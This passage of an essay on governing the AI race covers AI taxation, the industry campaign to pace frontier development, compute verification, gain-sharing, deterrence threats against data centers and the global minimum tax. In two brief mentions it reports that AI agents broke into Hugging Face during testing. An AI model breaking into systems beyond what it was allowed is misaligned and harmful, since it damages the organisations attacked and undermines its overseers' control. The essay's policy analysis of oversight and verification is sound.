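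If a state taxes AI, retaliation by other states could matter more than companies moving abroad. When several countries taxed digital services, the taxes fell mainly on American technology companies, and the US government threatened tariffs in response. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues suggest that smaller countries act as a group. The United States and China can better resist such threats, but each could call the other's AI tax a trade barrier.

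### The campaign to pace AI

A tax changes what firms earn by automating, while pacing would slow the arrival of more capable systems so that safety work and institutions could keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

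One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, started a wider campaign on September 12 with an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The plan allows companies to keep training models and has three steps:

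1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. Their support matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company will slow down if it expects its rivals to, provided the danger is in the middle range.

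Critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A speed limit can do this by making the leader harder to overtake. Protecting a lead doesn't explain why companies trailing Anthropic supported the idea, although all of the companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

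Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot punish it. This objection is strong against the first step on its own, but weaker if a law later gives the evaluators' reports some force.

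Competition law is another obstacle. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces what subscribers get for their money, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

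Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." A law that set the same limit for every company would make a private agreement unnecessary, but an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories.

China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic," according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. An agreement that froze the present ranking would offer China safety but keep it in second place. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, nevertheless urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their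 September talks.

Even a successful pacing agreement would restrain economic deployment only indirectly. If no company released a better model for two years, firms could still replace clerks with the agents already on sale. Workers and governments would gain time to prepare for stronger systems, but firms would have the same reason to automate.

### What inspectors would have to see

Neither government will slow down for long just because the other promises to. Verification technology would let the United States and China control the pace of AI "without having to naively trust one another," according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), which cites nuclear agreements as a precedent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare such measures now.

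Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. Few companies make them, so a registry could record each chip's owner and location. Large data centers are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. But Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger data center had a wide range, so inspectors relying only on satellite images could miss a large violation.

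Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing. A large training run usually links thousands of chips, which exchange enormous amounts of data for weeks. Inspectors could look for this pattern in a site's records, or limit the connections between groups of chips to make very large runs impractical. They would also have to confirm that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses.

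Ordinary commercial use leaves no such pattern. A company can divide the work among many small sites, and some open models run on an office computer. Chips that process invoices look much like chips that answer students' questions, and neither customers nor governments want foreign inspectors reading the data being processed. Models also increasingly train by practicing tasks, which can resemble ordinary use. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity even when the aim is to stop the most powerful systems.

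Two states could agree to limit how fast they automate jobs, but it would be hard for each to check that the other was complying. If they agreed to automate at most 5% of clerical work a year, an inspector would need payroll records from millions of firms, because a country's total computing use does not show how many people have lost their jobs. Tax offices have such records, but each government controls its own and could falsify them. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to check, but it would restrict hospitals as much as firms that were dismissing workers.

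Verification may also fail when it matters most. Tan concludes that it slows a race during development but becomes unstable near the end, when one side could break out of the agreement. If inspectors needed six months to confirm a violation and the violator needed four to finish its system, the other side would find out only after the system was complete. Deciding what counts as a violation would also be hard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes American testing of advanced models as voluntary and incomplete, and says that China has no agency clearly in charge of judging their risks.

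### Making second place worth more

A state has less reason to race if its rival has promised it part of the winnings. In the earlier contest for a $100 billion prize, for example, the winner might have to give the loser a fixed share.

| Winner gives the loser | Each country spends | Each expects, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

Both countries do better as the share rises, although sharing creates no new wealth. The arrangement in the last row works only if the technology would exist without either country's spending.

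Sharing could also prevent a reckless launch. In Tan's model, two states deploy AGI too early because the second one gets almost nothing. Tan proposes windfall clauses, which are promises made in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Tan's payoffs imply that the follower's share would have to be

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where, as before, π is the chance of safety, D is each state's loss in a disaster and I is the leader's investment. In the earlier example with D = 200, the share was 40%. If the disaster is twice as costly, it is 44%, and it never reaches half.

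Tan's other remedy is liability. A leader that expected to pay 2D after a disaster would count the harm to both states and wait. Tan thinks this could deter a reckless launch even if nobody could collect the money after a true catastrophe. But a company could not pay a sum that large, and no court can make the United States or China pay.

Enforcing a promise to share the gains is just as hard. The winner would be richer and more powerful, and could report low profits or refuse to pay. The two countries could reduce this risk by exchanging stock in their AI companies now, while neither knows who will win, and having a trustee in a third country hold the stock. Members of Congress who worry about Chinese AI would be unlikely to vote for this.

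Taxing AI in the country where people use it shares some of the gains without relying on the winner's generosity. In Wossnig's simulation, a foreign owner who paid no tax used its licence fees to buy up the importing country's businesses and ended up with about 69% of the capital. With a 10% levy, it ended up with 51%. Cheap open models also share the gains, and Chinese companies already release them for their own reasons.

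### Threatening data centers

According to Fudenberg and Koh, two proposals outline how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. One is *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The other is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), in which a state that saw its rival trying to gain dominance through AI could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centers physically.

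Such a threat lowers the payoff for racing alone. In the first game table, a state got 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. If an attack by its rival would destroy the state's lead and reduce its payoff to 0, a chance of attack above 25% would deter it from racing.

The threat must also be believable. Suppose a successful attack is worth 2 to the attacker, a war is worth −20, and joining the race is worth 1. The attacker would prefer to strike only if the chance of war were below about 4.5%. Few leaders could be that confident when two nuclear powers are involved, so the threat may not restrain anyone. Even if it is believable, a mistake could start a war.

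Mistakes are likely because a fire or a power cut can look like sabotage. Governments that feared a strike would also hide or bury their data centers, which would make verification harder.

The threat fits a race for superintelligence better than a race to automate offices. The data centers that run a bank's agents may also run hospital records, so an attack could immediately harm civilians. A government might risk that to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance, but it is unlikely to do so because the rival's factories adopted AI a year earlier. The treaty talk also mentions destroying violators' infrastructure as a possible penalty, after milder measures such as sanctions. An agreed procedure would make a misunderstanding less likely, but a nuclear power would probably still treat an attack on its territory as an act of war.

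### What each state can do alone

Some measures, such as protecting dismissed workers' income, are worthwhile whatever the rival state does. In the layoff model, if retraining and payments replaced 60% of lost wages instead of 30%, the two firms would automate 60% of tasks instead of 52.5%. But workers' total income would be 76% of its original level instead of 63%. The country would get more of the benefits of automation and less of the harm, and its firms would have no extra reason to move abroad.

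If cash payments provided the whole improvement, they would cost 18% of the original wage bill. Payroll taxes would be a poor way to fund them because they encourage firms to replace workers, while taxes on consumption or land would not. Generous payments can also weaken people's reasons to look for work, so wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who accept a worse job, may be better than a benefit that stops when they find one.

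Safety rules can also last without an agreement. In another essay, Amodei proposes mandatory technical testing for the most advanced models, like the testing airplanes go through. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require more openness from AI developers, without a promise from China or the rest of the United States to do the same. A government can apply such a rule to every model sold in its territory, so foreign companies gain no advantage there. Its own companies may still lose sales in countries with looser rules. A test before release also would not have stopped this summer's break-ins, which happened during testing.

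China's court rulings and employment guidelines are unilateral measures too. Such measures are least likely where firms depend on exports, which is also where an agreement would help most.

### The global minimum tax

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in corporate taxation. Each can attract companies by cutting its tax rate, but if all do, the companies stay where they are and every government collects less. The average official rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% by the early 2020s.

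In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. A tax haven gains little by staying out of the agreement, because companies there still pay 15% and other countries collect the difference. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can collect the missing $10 million itself. If it does not, the company's home country can, and if the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can.

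This worked on many smaller countries. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan began applying the rules in 2024. Ireland, long known for its 12.5% rate, raised it to 15% for large companies, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15%.

The agreement worked less well on the two states in the AI race. The US Congress never adopted the rules, and in January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. After American lawmakers proposed a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the other members of the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from the agreement's main enforcement rules. A wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still have to pay the minimum taxes that other countries charge on profits earned within their borders. China endorsed the agreement but had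 not written the rules into law by the end of 2025.

An automation tax could use the same design. If one country did not tax its exporters' use of AI, the countries that bought their products could charge the tax and keep the revenue. Exporters would then gain nothing from their government's refusal to join. But the United States could probably win an exemption again, and most of the companies with the best models are American.

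Countries that accepted the minimum rate have also kept other ways to compete. The agreement lets a company subtract a percentage of its payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment from the profits subject to the extra tax. That percentage is falling to 5%, at which point a $10 billion data center would still shield $500 million of profit a year from the extra tax. Governments can also offer certain tax credits and cash grants without triggering much extra tax, so they can still subsidize data centers to attract them.
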